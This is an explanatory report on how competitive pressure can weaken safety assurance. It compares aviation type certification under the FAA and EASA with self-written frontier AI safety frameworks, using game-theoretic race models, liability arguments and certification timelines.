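# Uniform Certification Requirements and Competitive Pressure on Safety Assurance in Aviation and Frontier AI

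## What are certification and assurance, and how could competition weaken them?

Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that a product is acceptably safe, and the work of producing them. An aircraft manufacturer does this work by analysing possible failures, running tests and presenting the results to an aviation authority. A developer of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) does it by testing a model for dangerous abilities and deciding which safeguards the model needs. The work costs money and delays sales, so competing firms have a reason to do less of it. Aircraft manufacturers have to satisfy an authority, under broadly similar rules, before they can sell, while AI developers mostly write their own rules.

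### The basic terms

Engineers in high-risk industries often set out their assurance in a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and quotes a standard definition: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. If the application or environment changes, the argument may no longer hold. Assurance scope means what the assurance work covers: which products, hazards and tests, how deep the tests go, and whether any outsider checks them.

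Certification is a formal finding by an authority or independent body that a product meets set requirements. *Article 1* (2018), the opening part of EU Regulation 2018/1139 as published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), contrasts certification with a "declaration", a written statement of compliance that a firm makes on its own responsibility. The same tests might support either document, but a certificate means that someone other than the firm has assessed the product and vouches for the result. The airworthiness chapter, EASA's *SECTION I* (2018), requires certification for the design of every aircraft, engine and propeller that it covers. This approval is called a type certificate, and later changes to the design also need certification.

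AI has no equivalent of the type certificate. The central document is the safety framework, in which a developer sets out how it tests for severe risks and which safeguards it then applies. A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow such a framework. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describes these frameworks as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The developer chooses its own risk thresholds and may not make materially false statements about its compliance. A California State Assembly committee analysis called this approach "very light-touch". Because the developer needs nobody's approval to release a model, a safety framework is much closer to what EU aviation law calls a declaration than to a certificate.

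Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but definitions differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as those that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer with better data or methods could therefore come close to the best models without crossing that threshold.

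### Brakes and a cyber-capable model

Suppose a manufacturer designs wheel brakes for a new airliner. Its engineers list what could go wrong, such as a leaking hydraulic line or a worn disc, and work out how much further the aircraft would roll in each case. They test the brakes on a rig and then on a runway, and argue from the results that the aircraft will still stop in time. All of this work is assurance, and its scope includes choices such as whether to test worn brakes on the runway as well as new ones. Certification is the authority's finding, after examining the argument, that the design meets its requirements.

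The AI example comes from OpenAI, which announced in August 2026 that early tests of Astra, an unreleased model, could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level could attack well-defended systems by itself, without instructions on how to do it, according to a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu, a member of the US Congress. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the measures that followed, including stricter isolation of the computers on which the company trains and tests Astra and automated monitoring whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI set the threshold in its own safety framework and judged for itself whether Astra might have crossed it.

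Aviation is the usual comparison for AI because authorities check aircraft designs before anyone may sell them and the industry has a strong safety record. *Certified Safe* (2024), for example, bases an approval scheme for AI models on the American type certification process. The two fields seem quite different at first. Aircraft are physical products with long development cycles, and their accidents are visible and counted, while a developer can change an AI model from one week to the next and some of the harm it causes may never be recorded.

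### The erosion argument

Competitive erosion is the weakening of assurance that results when a firm can gain on its rivals by doing less of it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, sets out at length how competition could erode assurance in AI. The argument has four steps.

1. Assurance costs money and time.
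2. Buyers cannot easily see how much of it a firm has done.
3. A firm that does less can therefore sell sooner or cheaper without losing customers.
4. Its rivals then face pressure to follow.

There is good evidence for the first step of the argument. After seeing the Astra results, and after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped one form of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring would take roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. A month later, it confirmed that, for safety reasons, it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). These episodes are also evidence against any crude version of the argument, because OpenAI accepted the delays and the extra computing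 despite facing strong competition.

Askell and colleagues point out that passengers cannot judge aviation software for themselves, and that users of a complex AI model have the same problem. Experts outside the company do only slightly better. Brundage and colleagues surveyed third-party testing at the end of 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and that developers' published reports often left out how the tests worked. They warn of adverse selection, in which careful developers bear higher costs while less careful ones make similar claims for less.

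The third step holds only if speed or price wins business, and the argument is much weaker where speed brings little advantage. Being first can bring a firm customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce data, hardware and researchers. But Askell and colleagues concede that this advantage may not exist in AI. A firm that comes second can learn from the leader's research and from how the market reacts, and in some studies of other industries, latecomers often do better.

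If speed is worth something, each firm has a reason to cut its testing. A firm that does so can expect to finish ahead of some rivals, who can regain their places by cutting too. Once all have cut, the order is much the same as before and every product is riskier. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem because every firm would prefer that all had kept up their testing, yet each expects to gain by cutting its own. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a similar concern from OpenAI's Charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further and describes developers who often cut planned safety evaluations short after a rival's announcement. Confirming that would require test plans and dates from inside the companies.

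Companies also have reasons to make their products safe. Unsafe products bring lawsuits, lost reputation and tougher regulation, and many people who work at these companies care about the harm their products might do. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expects developers to want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979. But an accident on that scale can set back a whole industry, as Brundage and colleagues note. The firm that causes it therefore bears only part of the loss, which weakens its incentive to prevent one, and careful firms suffer for a careless rival's mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition can push developers towards less evaluation, but cautions that it does not always reduce safety and that its effects have to be established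 in each setting.

Drug companies also gain from getting to market early, but they have not raced each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make firms in established industries pay for more of the harm they cause, which raises the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers accept.

### Doing less without breaking a promise

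A firm can weaken assurance without lying, because safety promises tend to be general while the scope of assurance is a matter of detail. It can narrow that scope in at least six ways and still keep its promises. The examples below illustrate these methods but do not prove that competition was the motive.

- Fewer products covered. A developer has many versions of a model at once, including snapshots from training, special versions for customers and internal research models. Brundage and colleagues use the phrase "portfolio blindness" for an audit that examines the best-behaved one and lets it stand for the rest. The finding is true of the version examined, and a riskier one goes unchecked.
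- Fewer hazards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. A developer that shortens its list of hazards can go on complying with its framework to the letter.
- Shallower tests. An evaluator who can only send a model questions and read the answers learns less than one who can inspect its internal workings. Both can call the result external testing.
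- Shorter testing. The lowest of the four audit levels that Brundage and colleagues propose typically takes a few weeks and concentrates on a single system. The next takes months and looks at the company's practices as well, and the third runs for years.
- No outside check. Under SB 53, large developers have to report the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A developer that used none could apparently comply by reporting exactly that.
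- Narrower definitions. In SB 53, a "catastrophic" risk is one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain listed kinds. A promise to manage catastrophic risk, in that sense, does not extend to an incident that could injure forty. Even within one company the phrase may vary: OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the new laws, acknowledges that its older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

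A smaller scope is sometimes the right choice, because some tests are redundant and a hazard can turn out to be less serious than people feared. Whether a cut counts as erosion depends on the reason for it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. If a rival's launch set that schedule, doing so is competitive erosion, even if the developer has kept every published commitment.

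### Same rules, same costs, neutral effect

The obvious remedy is to make every competitor meet the same requirement. People who favour this often treat three claims as one: that the rules are the same for everyone, that the costs are the same, and that the effect on competition is neutral. A burden is competitively neutral if it does not shift advantage between rivals for reasons unrelated to the safety of their products. EU aviation law separates at least two of these ideas. In EASA's text, the principal objective is a "high uniform level of civil aviation safety", and a level playing field for firms appears separately among the further aims.

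The same rule can cost some developers more than others. If a law required every AI developer to monitor its models as OpenAI now does, developers with different research programmes would face different costs. The 20% figure is an overall estimate, and OpenAI reports that the cost varies substantially between kinds of training and testing.

Different rules can also cost manufacturers the same amount. Suppose one country's authority demands $10 million of flight tests from a manufacturer and another's demands $10 million of factory inspections. Neither manufacturer has a cost advantage, but their customers receive different evidence, and the second country's authority would miss a hazard that only flight tests reveal.

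Certification can also favor some companies over others when the rules and the costs are the same for everyone. The Common Criteria are an international standard for certifying the security of computer products. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a 2021 survey in which certification took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost. The roadmap focuses on smaller firms, for which the same bill is a larger share of sales. A bill of $1 million is 0.1% of annual sales for a company that sells $1 billion a year and 10% for one that sells $10 million, so the larger company gains an advantage even if its product is no safer.

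Finally, unequal rules can be an attempt to keep competition neutral. SB 53 reserves its fuller duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Giving lighter duties to a company with fewer resources may leave it and its larger rival in about the same competitive position as before the law. But revenue is a poor guide to which companies compete with each other. A newcomer with rich investors and few sales could train a model as capable as the leaders' and compete with them while having only the lighter duties.

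## When does a common requirement remove the reward for cutting assurance?

A common requirement removes the reward for cutting assurance when a firm can expect to lose more than it gains by cutting. This depends on what the assurance costs, how likely the authority is to notice a cut, and whether the rule covers every rival. An example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine.

### Two firms and one market

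Two firms sell similar products in a market worth 100. Full assurance costs a firm 20 and reduced assurance costs 5. If both choose the same level, they split the market evenly. If only one cuts assurance, it launches earlier and takes 70. Each firm that cuts also damages public trust in the industry, which lowers each firm's profit by 10. The table gives one firm's profit in each case.

| | Rival assures fully | Rival cuts |
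|---|---|---|
| **Firm assures fully** | 50 − 20 = 30 | 30 − 20 − 10 = 0 |
| **Firm cuts** | 70 − 5 − 10 = 55 | 50 − 5 − 20 = 25 |

A firm that cuts assurance earns 55 instead of 30 if its rival assures fully, and 25 instead of 0 if its rival also cuts. The gain is 25 either way, so a firm that cares only about profit will cut regardless of what it expects its rival to do. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms cut and earn 25 each, although they would have earned 30 each if both had assured fully.

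Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety, and four of them correspond to numbers in the table. Cooperation is easier when the shared gain from it is large (here only 5 each) and when a firm that cooperates alone loses little (here it earns 0 instead of 25). It is also easier when exploiting a careful rival brings little advantage (here 25) and when everyone suffers badly if all firms cut assurance (here each loses 20 in public trust). The fifth condition, trust between developers, makes no difference in this example because a firm certain that its rival will cooperate still gains by cutting assurance.

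Now suppose that an authority requires full assurance, detects a cut with probability p, and then imposes a penalty S. A firm that cuts faces an expected penalty of p × S, so complying is more profitable when p × S is greater than 25. If the authority catches half of all cuts, the penalty has to exceed 50. If it catches one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 250, which is two and a half times the value of the whole market and more than either firm could pay, so a larger fine cannot make up for detection this weak.

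A more expensive requirement needs stronger enforcement. Let full assurance cost C. A firm that cuts assurance gains 20 in sales, saves C − 5 on assurance and loses 10 in public trust, for a total gain of C + 5. When C is 20, this is the 25 in the table. If C doubles to 40, the gain rises to 45, and an authority that catches half of all cuts has to raise its penalty from just over 50 to just over 90. The stronger penalty is needed even though the requirement is still uniform, because uniformity keeps two compliant firms level with each other but doesn't reduce what either could gain by cheating.

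The cost also affects whether the firms want the rule. They earn 50 − C each if both comply and 25 each if both cut, so if C exceeds 25, both would prefer no rule. The rule may still be worth having, because the table leaves out harm to anyone except the firms, but the authority can no longer count on the industry's support.

A market gate, which bars a product from sale until the authority approves it, makes enforcement easier because a firm must present its evidence before it earns anything. Against a compliant rival, a firm that cuts assurance would earn 55 if the reviewers missed the cut. If they caught it, the firm would sell nothing and lose the 5 it had spent. Compliance is more profitable, even without a fine, as long as reviewers catch more than about 42% of cuts.

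### When one rival is outside the rule

Suppose the rule binds only one of the two firms, and the other sells to the same customers from a country without the rule. The outside firm cuts assurance and earns 55. The regulated firm complies, because the expected penalty is still more than 25, and its profit falls from 30 to 0. If full assurance cost more than 20, the regulated firm would make a loss and might leave the market to the firm with weaker assurance.

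Two countries with the same rule can also produce this result. Suppose both set a penalty of 100, but one authority catches half of all cuts and the other catches one in five, so the expected penalties are 50 and 20. The firm under the stricter authority complies and earns 0. Its rival cuts and earns 35 after the expected penalty, which is more than the 30 it would earn by complying.

Gaps in coverage can also matter when one firm supplies another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Both can invest in safety, and they share the revenue. A weak minimum standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, because the developer can spend less on safety, knowing that the specialist will have to make up the difference. Suitable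 standards for both firms work as a commitment device and can leave the product safer and both firms better off.

The backfiring result may not be general. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models competition among several specialists and finds no such effect. He attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. In his model, minimum standards raise investment in safety at either level, although strict ones reduce profits and may drive the AI provider out of the market.

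### How far firms cut in models of AI races

In the worked example, a firm either cuts assurance or does not. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models a race to build the first powerful AI in which each team chooses how far to cut. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds, and if the project fails, there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

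If none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(e × n), capped at 1, where e is enmity. When µ and e equal 1, two teams choose a level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose a level of 1 and take no risk.

In each version of the model, the most capable team wins, just as it would if every team had chosen full safety. Requiring full safety of every team would therefore remove the risk without changing any team's place. This is the best case for a common rule, and it depends on the rule applying to every team.

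Adding firms can increase the pressure to cut safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. A penalty large enough to stop two competitors from cutting assurance may therefore be too small to stop ten.

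Firms that are behind may have the most reason to cut assurance. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that decide when to deploy a technology that could harm them both. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. A capable laggard facing a bitter enemy cuts corners on safety to gamble for the lead. Making the riskiest versions of the technology safer can also tempt states to deploy versions they would otherwise have left alone, which is a form of risk compensation. The model applies only partly to companies, because states have no authority above them to impose p or S.

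A recent experiment gives some support to the idea that falling behind matters. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers who chose in each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices added to the player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Neither raising the maximum from 60% to 90% nor players' general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose unsafe development. Players were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind tended to choose it more than those who were ahead.

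The data did not support the preregistered hypotheses, and the findings on the effects of rivals' behaviour come from later exploratory analysis. Volunteers in a game are also a poor stand-in for corporate boards. But if the pattern holds, an authority may achieve more by showing each firm that its rivals are complying than by raising a penalty that is already high.

### Agreements and restraint without a regulator

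Firms could also bind themselves to develop safely. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds the option of a mutual promise to the race model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where safe development is slower and costs more. The promise takes effect only if both developers make it, and a developer that then breaks it faces a sanction. A developer that refuses to promise is free to take risks, but its rival will then take them too.

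In the worked example, a firm that refused to sign such an agreement would earn 25, because its rival would also cut assurance. If both sign and comply, they earn 30 each. A firm could gain only by signing and then cheating, so the agreement needs sanctions. In the simulations of Han and colleagues, cheats could appear when punishment was inefficient. Some AI safety frameworks contain competitor clauses with the same conditional form, which let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones.

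Fear of a catastrophe might restrain firms even without an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine this possibility in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a model of two firms that can speed up or pause as they like. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if this risk is low, but if it is high, the leader slows down to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

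A rule can prevent cuts to assurance much more easily in that middle range than in the worked example. Each firm would keep up its assurance if it were confident that its rival would, so the authority mainly has to give firms that confidence, and a modest penalty might be enough.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that when the winner gains a sizeable advantage and everyone shares the damage, the players in its model race however large the catastrophe would be. The payoff table shows how shared damage can fail to deter a firm. The firm loses 10 if its rival cuts assurance, whether or not it cuts too, so that loss doesn't affect its decision. Holding back helps the firm only if that alone reduces the danger, or if the rival notices and holds back too.

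Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their newest capabilities, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they assume a firm that stops developing can never restart. If rivals are slow to learn that a firm has stopped, racing until a disaster occurs can become self-sustaining.

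Armstrong and colleagues found almost the reverse. With two teams and µ and e equal to 1, the chance of disaster in their model rises from 50% to 67% when the teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival takes more risk to stay ahead. But their teams choose a safety level only once and cannot respond to what they see. Frontier developers release new models often and watch each other closely, so the models with repeated choices, which support disclosure, seem the better guide.

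### Can assurance pay for itself?

If careful firms gained enough from being careful, they would not need a rule. In the worked example, let T be the value of the public trust that a firm loses by cutting its own assurance, so that its gain from cutting is 35 − T. With T at its original value of 10, the firm gains 25 by cutting. If T were more than 35, the firm would keep up its assurance out of self-interest. Liability has the same effect if the firm that cut has to pay.

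*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers already benefit in this way from good safety records. American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, so a voluntary standard can influence what a court expects of a developer, and a developer that has documented its work can better defend itself. The paper cites a 1932 case in which operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of the duty of care, although going without one was common practice. On that reasoning, a developer could not excuse a cut in assurance by showing that its rivals had made the same one. The paper also reports research in the nuclear industry in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thorough records of governance can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get.

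Tsoy's model supports this view for everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice. Such errors damage the agency's reputation, and competition generally leads firms like it to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But the company that supplies the underlying AI model may invest too little, because it does not receive the full benefit of making the model safer. Tsoy does not analyse catastrophic risks.

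The argument is weaker for severe harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that much of the harm from AI falls on third parties. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns. In the American nuclear industry, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability at the maximum insurance available, but Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the cap does not limit the damage an accident could cause. Trust and liability can lower the penalty that a rule needs, but they are unlikely to replace the rule for the worst outcomes.

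In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) reach a similar view from a model of when firms choose to release a new AI technology. They find that well-designed liability can align the industry's joint interest with society's, but that each firm may still rush to release first, sometimes only because it fears missing out if its rival does. They think direct regulation may be justified in such cases.

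### Fixing a bad standard in place

A common rule protects its standard even if that standard is wasteful or incomplete. If a firm finds a way to produce the same evidence at a cost of 8 instead of 20, but the rule prescribes the old method, the firm has to keep spending 20 and has no reason to look for better methods. If the standard omits a hazard, every firm that does only what the rule requires will fail to address it.

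Kierans and colleagues describe how this happened in Japan's nuclear industry. Research on its governance before the 2011 Fukushima accident found that serious safety problems had persisted despite formal compliance, and that officials and operators had overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge". They also argue that documentation rules for aviation software have helped innovation by making liability more predictable. So detailed rules don't necessarily prevent innovation, but full compliance with them doesn't prove safety.

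A rule can also be too strict. In the race model that Han and colleagues use, suppose an unsafe developer works one and a half times as fast as a safe one. If the unsafe developer's chance of disaster is below about 33%, risk-taking is better for the developers as a group, and punishing it makes them worse off. Above about 78%, safe development wins out without any punishment. A rule has a conflict to resolve only between those figures, where safe development is better for the group but does not win out on its own. An authority may not know which range applies until the technology is in wide use.

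Those percentages should not be read as advice on frontier AI, because a disaster in this model harms only the developer that took the risk. That is why a one-in-three chance of disaster can look acceptable. If a disaster also harmed the public, there would be a case for a rule at a much lower risk. Choi and colleagues give another reason for caution, which is that firms sometimes wait too long, each hoping to learn from its rival's release whether the technology is safe. A rule that made them wait longer would then be a mistake.

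An authority can reduce the danger of a bad standard by specifying the evidence it wants and leaving the method to the firm. But reviewers then have to judge whether an unfamiliar method is good enough, and they may miss more cuts. If the chance of detecting a cut fell from one half to one quarter, the penalty in the worked example would have to double, from just over 50 to just over 100.

### Raising rivals' costs

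Firms sometimes ask for regulation of their own industry for reasons that may have little to do with safety. In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the theory of raising rivals' costs, which holds that a firm can profit from a measure that increases its own costs if the measure hurts its competitors more.

In a variation on the example that leaves out public trust, a large firm sells 82 and a small one sells 18. Each spends 5 on reduced assurance, so they earn 77 and 13. A rule then requires full assurance, which costs each firm 20 whatever its sales, much as an aircraft manufacturer has to certify a design however few aircraft it sells. The small firm would lose 2, so it leaves the market. The large firm takes over its customers and earns 80, which is 3 more than before even though its assurance costs have risen by 15.

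Fudenberg and Koh cite a warning from critics of proposals to slow down frontier AI that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents. But in the original example, firms have an honest reason to want a common requirement, because two equal firms earn 25 each without it and 30 each with it. Bueno de Mesquita says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that companies may support common rules because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

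An observer can therefore learn little about a company's motives from its support for regulation, and more from the details of the rules it supports. A company that wants relief from competitive pressure should favour strong detection of violations, including its own, and should not object to cheaper ways for small firms to produce the same evidence. A company that wants to raise its rivals' costs would resist those cheaper methods and prefer requirements it already meets.

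The two motives can also lead to the same outcome. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, having fewer firms reduces the pressure to choose speed over safety, so a rule that drove out small competitors might both make the race safer and enrich the remaining companies. To gain the safety without rewarding incumbents, an authority would have to make compliance costs depend less on a firm's size.

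## How are aircraft manufacturers held to the same requirements, and do they pay the same?

Manufacturers of large airliners have to meet broadly the same written requirements before they can sell a new design, but their costs differ. A firm can spend less by modifying an existing aircraft, because it can keep parts of an older approval. A firm that sells thousands of aircraft can also spread the cost over many more sales than one that sells a few hundred.

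### Type certification step by step

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies them in the EU. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases and EASA's *From idea to the sky* divides it into four stages, but the work is much the same.

The manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, once its design is reasonably settled. The FAA assigns a project manager and makes an initial risk assessment. EASA also has to approve the manufacturer as a design organisation, which means checking that it has the procedures, skills and resources to do the work.

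The authority then sets the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet. For a large airliner, most of them come from Part 25 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR Part 25) or from its European counterpart, CS-25. If a design has a feature that the rules' writers did not foresee, the authority adds special conditions. For example, Airbus built an extra fuel tank into the fuselage of the A321XLR, a long-range version of an existing airliner. CS-25 did not fully cover such a tank, so EASA wrote special conditions on crash safety, fire and protecting the people on board.

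Part 25 and CS-25 are similar but not identical, and Air Data News' *FAA proposes certification changes aligned with Europe to speed aircraft approvals* notes that the remaining differences can add time and complexity. In June 2026 the FAA proposed changes to its rules that would bring them closer to international standards and reduce the need for special conditions and exemptions. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* reports that these case-by-case decisions can require the manufacturer to provide more data and the FAA to do more analysis before the certification basis is settled.

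Next, the manufacturer and the authority agree on the means of compliance, which is how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each rule. For the wheel brakes described earlier, that might be a calculation, a test on a rig and a test on a runway. The FAA records difficult questions in issue papers, which it uses to track negotiations with the applicant while "maintaining a standardized position within the FAA" (FAA, 2010). Without a process like this, two project teams could read the same rule differently for two competitors.

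The manufacturer then carries out the tests and analysis, which is usually the longest part of the process. EASA's experts review documents and watch tests. The FAA checks that prototypes match the approved drawings, authorises its official flight tests and decides whether the design meets each requirement. For the A321XLR, EASA and Airbus held more than 400 technical meetings, three test aircraft flew 900 hours, and EASA signed off more than 500 documents.

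American law lets the FAA delegate some of this checking to organisations, including manufacturers, whose employees then act on the FAA's behalf. The FAA denies that this amounts to self-certification and says that it remains directly involved in testing new and novel features. It also argues that, because similar programmes exist in Europe, delegation helps the country keep "a level playing field with foreign competitors". But if the American and European authorities lightened their checks to match each other's, assurance could weaken even though every manufacturer still faced the same written rules.

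When the authority is satisfied, it issues the type certificate. This approves the design but not the factory, so the FAA separately audits the manufacturer's quality system and issues a production certificate. Each new aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA can let manufacturers' employees issue these. Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* that the FAA gave Boeing back that authority for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in July 2026, after an eight-month safety review.

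The manufacturer's duties continue after the aircraft enters service, as part of what is called continuing airworthiness. The manufacturer must report any occurrence that could make the aircraft unsafe and submit a proposed correction to EASA for approval. Assurance lasts as long as the aircraft type keeps flying, and a firm that did too little at the start may have to pay for repairs later.

### A shared standard for software

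Modern airliners depend on software, which can fail in ways that no one can find by inspecting a part. Manufacturers usually show compliance by following a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. The text is the same because it was written by a joint committee of two standards bodies, the American RTCA and the European EUROCAE, and both the FAA and EASA accept it.

Engineers start with the whole aircraft and ask what would happen if a system failed. The worse the consequences, the stronger the evidence they need. *Certification of Aircraft, Design and Production* explains that the usual target for failures that could destroy the aircraft is a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and that no single failure may be enough to destroy it.

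The engineers then give each piece of software a level from A to E. Level A is for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, and it has 71 objectives. Level D, for software whose failure would have minor effects, has 26, and Level E has none. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the software releases a brake only when the aircraft is moving and the pilot has let go of the pedal, the testers have to vary each condition separately.

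A supplier that sells the same flight computer to Boeing and Airbus can prepare much of its evidence once. Neither manufacturer can gain an advantage by choosing a country with a shorter list of software objectives. But DO-178C mainly gives confidence that software meets its requirements. If engineers underestimate the effects of a failure, or write a dangerous requirement, a team can follow the standard and still produce unsafe software.

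### The market gate

Both the European Union and the United States require airliners to be certified before they enter service. EASA's *Aircraft certification* states that a new type must have its certificate before it enters operation. In the United States, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), an aircraft generally needs both a type certificate and an airworthiness certificate before an airline can carry passengers in it.

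This gives the authority much power over the design. Before the FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX 7 in August 2026, it required changes to give pilots clearer information and warnings and to stop the engine inlet from overheating (Xinhua, *U.S. aviation authority certifies Boeing 737 MAX-7*, 2026).

Waiting is expensive because a manufacturer has spent most of its development budget by the time it reaches the final tests. If it has spent $10 billion and its capital costs 8% a year (both invented figures), each year of delay costs $800 million. Suppliers can also cause delays. In September 2026 Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, announced another delay to the 777X because its engines were still awaiting approval, according to the German report *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*.

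The same certification requirements are harder on some manufacturers than on others. While Boeing waited for approval of the 737 MAX 7, it could sell other versions of the 737. A newcomer with a single design has nothing to sell until that design is approved, so a delay that would only inconvenience an established manufacturer may put the newcomer out of business.

### How long certification takes and what it costs

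The best figures on duration come from the authorities, and the table lists them alongside three Boeing projects. The 787 figures deserve less confidence because they come from marketing material by Siemens, which sells engineering software.

| Project | Approval | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large aircraft, usual range | New type | 5 to 7 years | EASA, December 2024 |
| Any new aircraft type | New type | 5 to 9 years | FAA, July 2025 |
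| Boeing 787 | New type | 8 years | Siemens, undated |
| Modified aircraft, usual range | Amended certificate | 3 to 5 years | FAA, July 2025 |
| First Boeing 737 MAX | Amended certificate | about 5 years, 2012 to 2017 | FAA, July 2025 |
| Boeing 737 MAX 7 | Amended certificate | almost 10 years, to August 2026 | Xinhua |

A modified aircraft is usually quicker to certify than a new one, but the 737 MAX 7 took longer than the FAA's upper figure for a new type. Modified aircraft can also need extensive testing. Boeing (2026) counted nearly 1,000 test flights in the programme to certify the 737-10, the largest MAX.

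Cost figures are much less useful, because most cover the whole development of an aircraft. *Aircraft development costs*, adapted from a 2010 book by J. Bowen, lists $13.4 billion for the 787 and $14.4 billion for the Airbus A380, in 2004 dollars. Leeham News' *Bjorn's Corner* reports that Boeing expected the 787 to cost $5.5 billion and that it cost four times as much, about $22 billion. Inflation explains only part of the gap between the $13.4 billion and $22 billion figures, and the sources may include different costs.

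Neither source shows how much of the money went on certification, which is hard to measure. A responsible manufacturer would test its brakes even if no authority required it, so the cost of the requirement is only the extra testing, paperwork and delay, which accountants cannot easily separate from ordinary engineering. Siemens puts the cost of certifying a commercial aircraft at $100 million but also claims that certification sometimes costs as much as development. For a large airliner, those two claims differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Any single figure for the cost of certifying an airliner is therefore no more than a rough guess.

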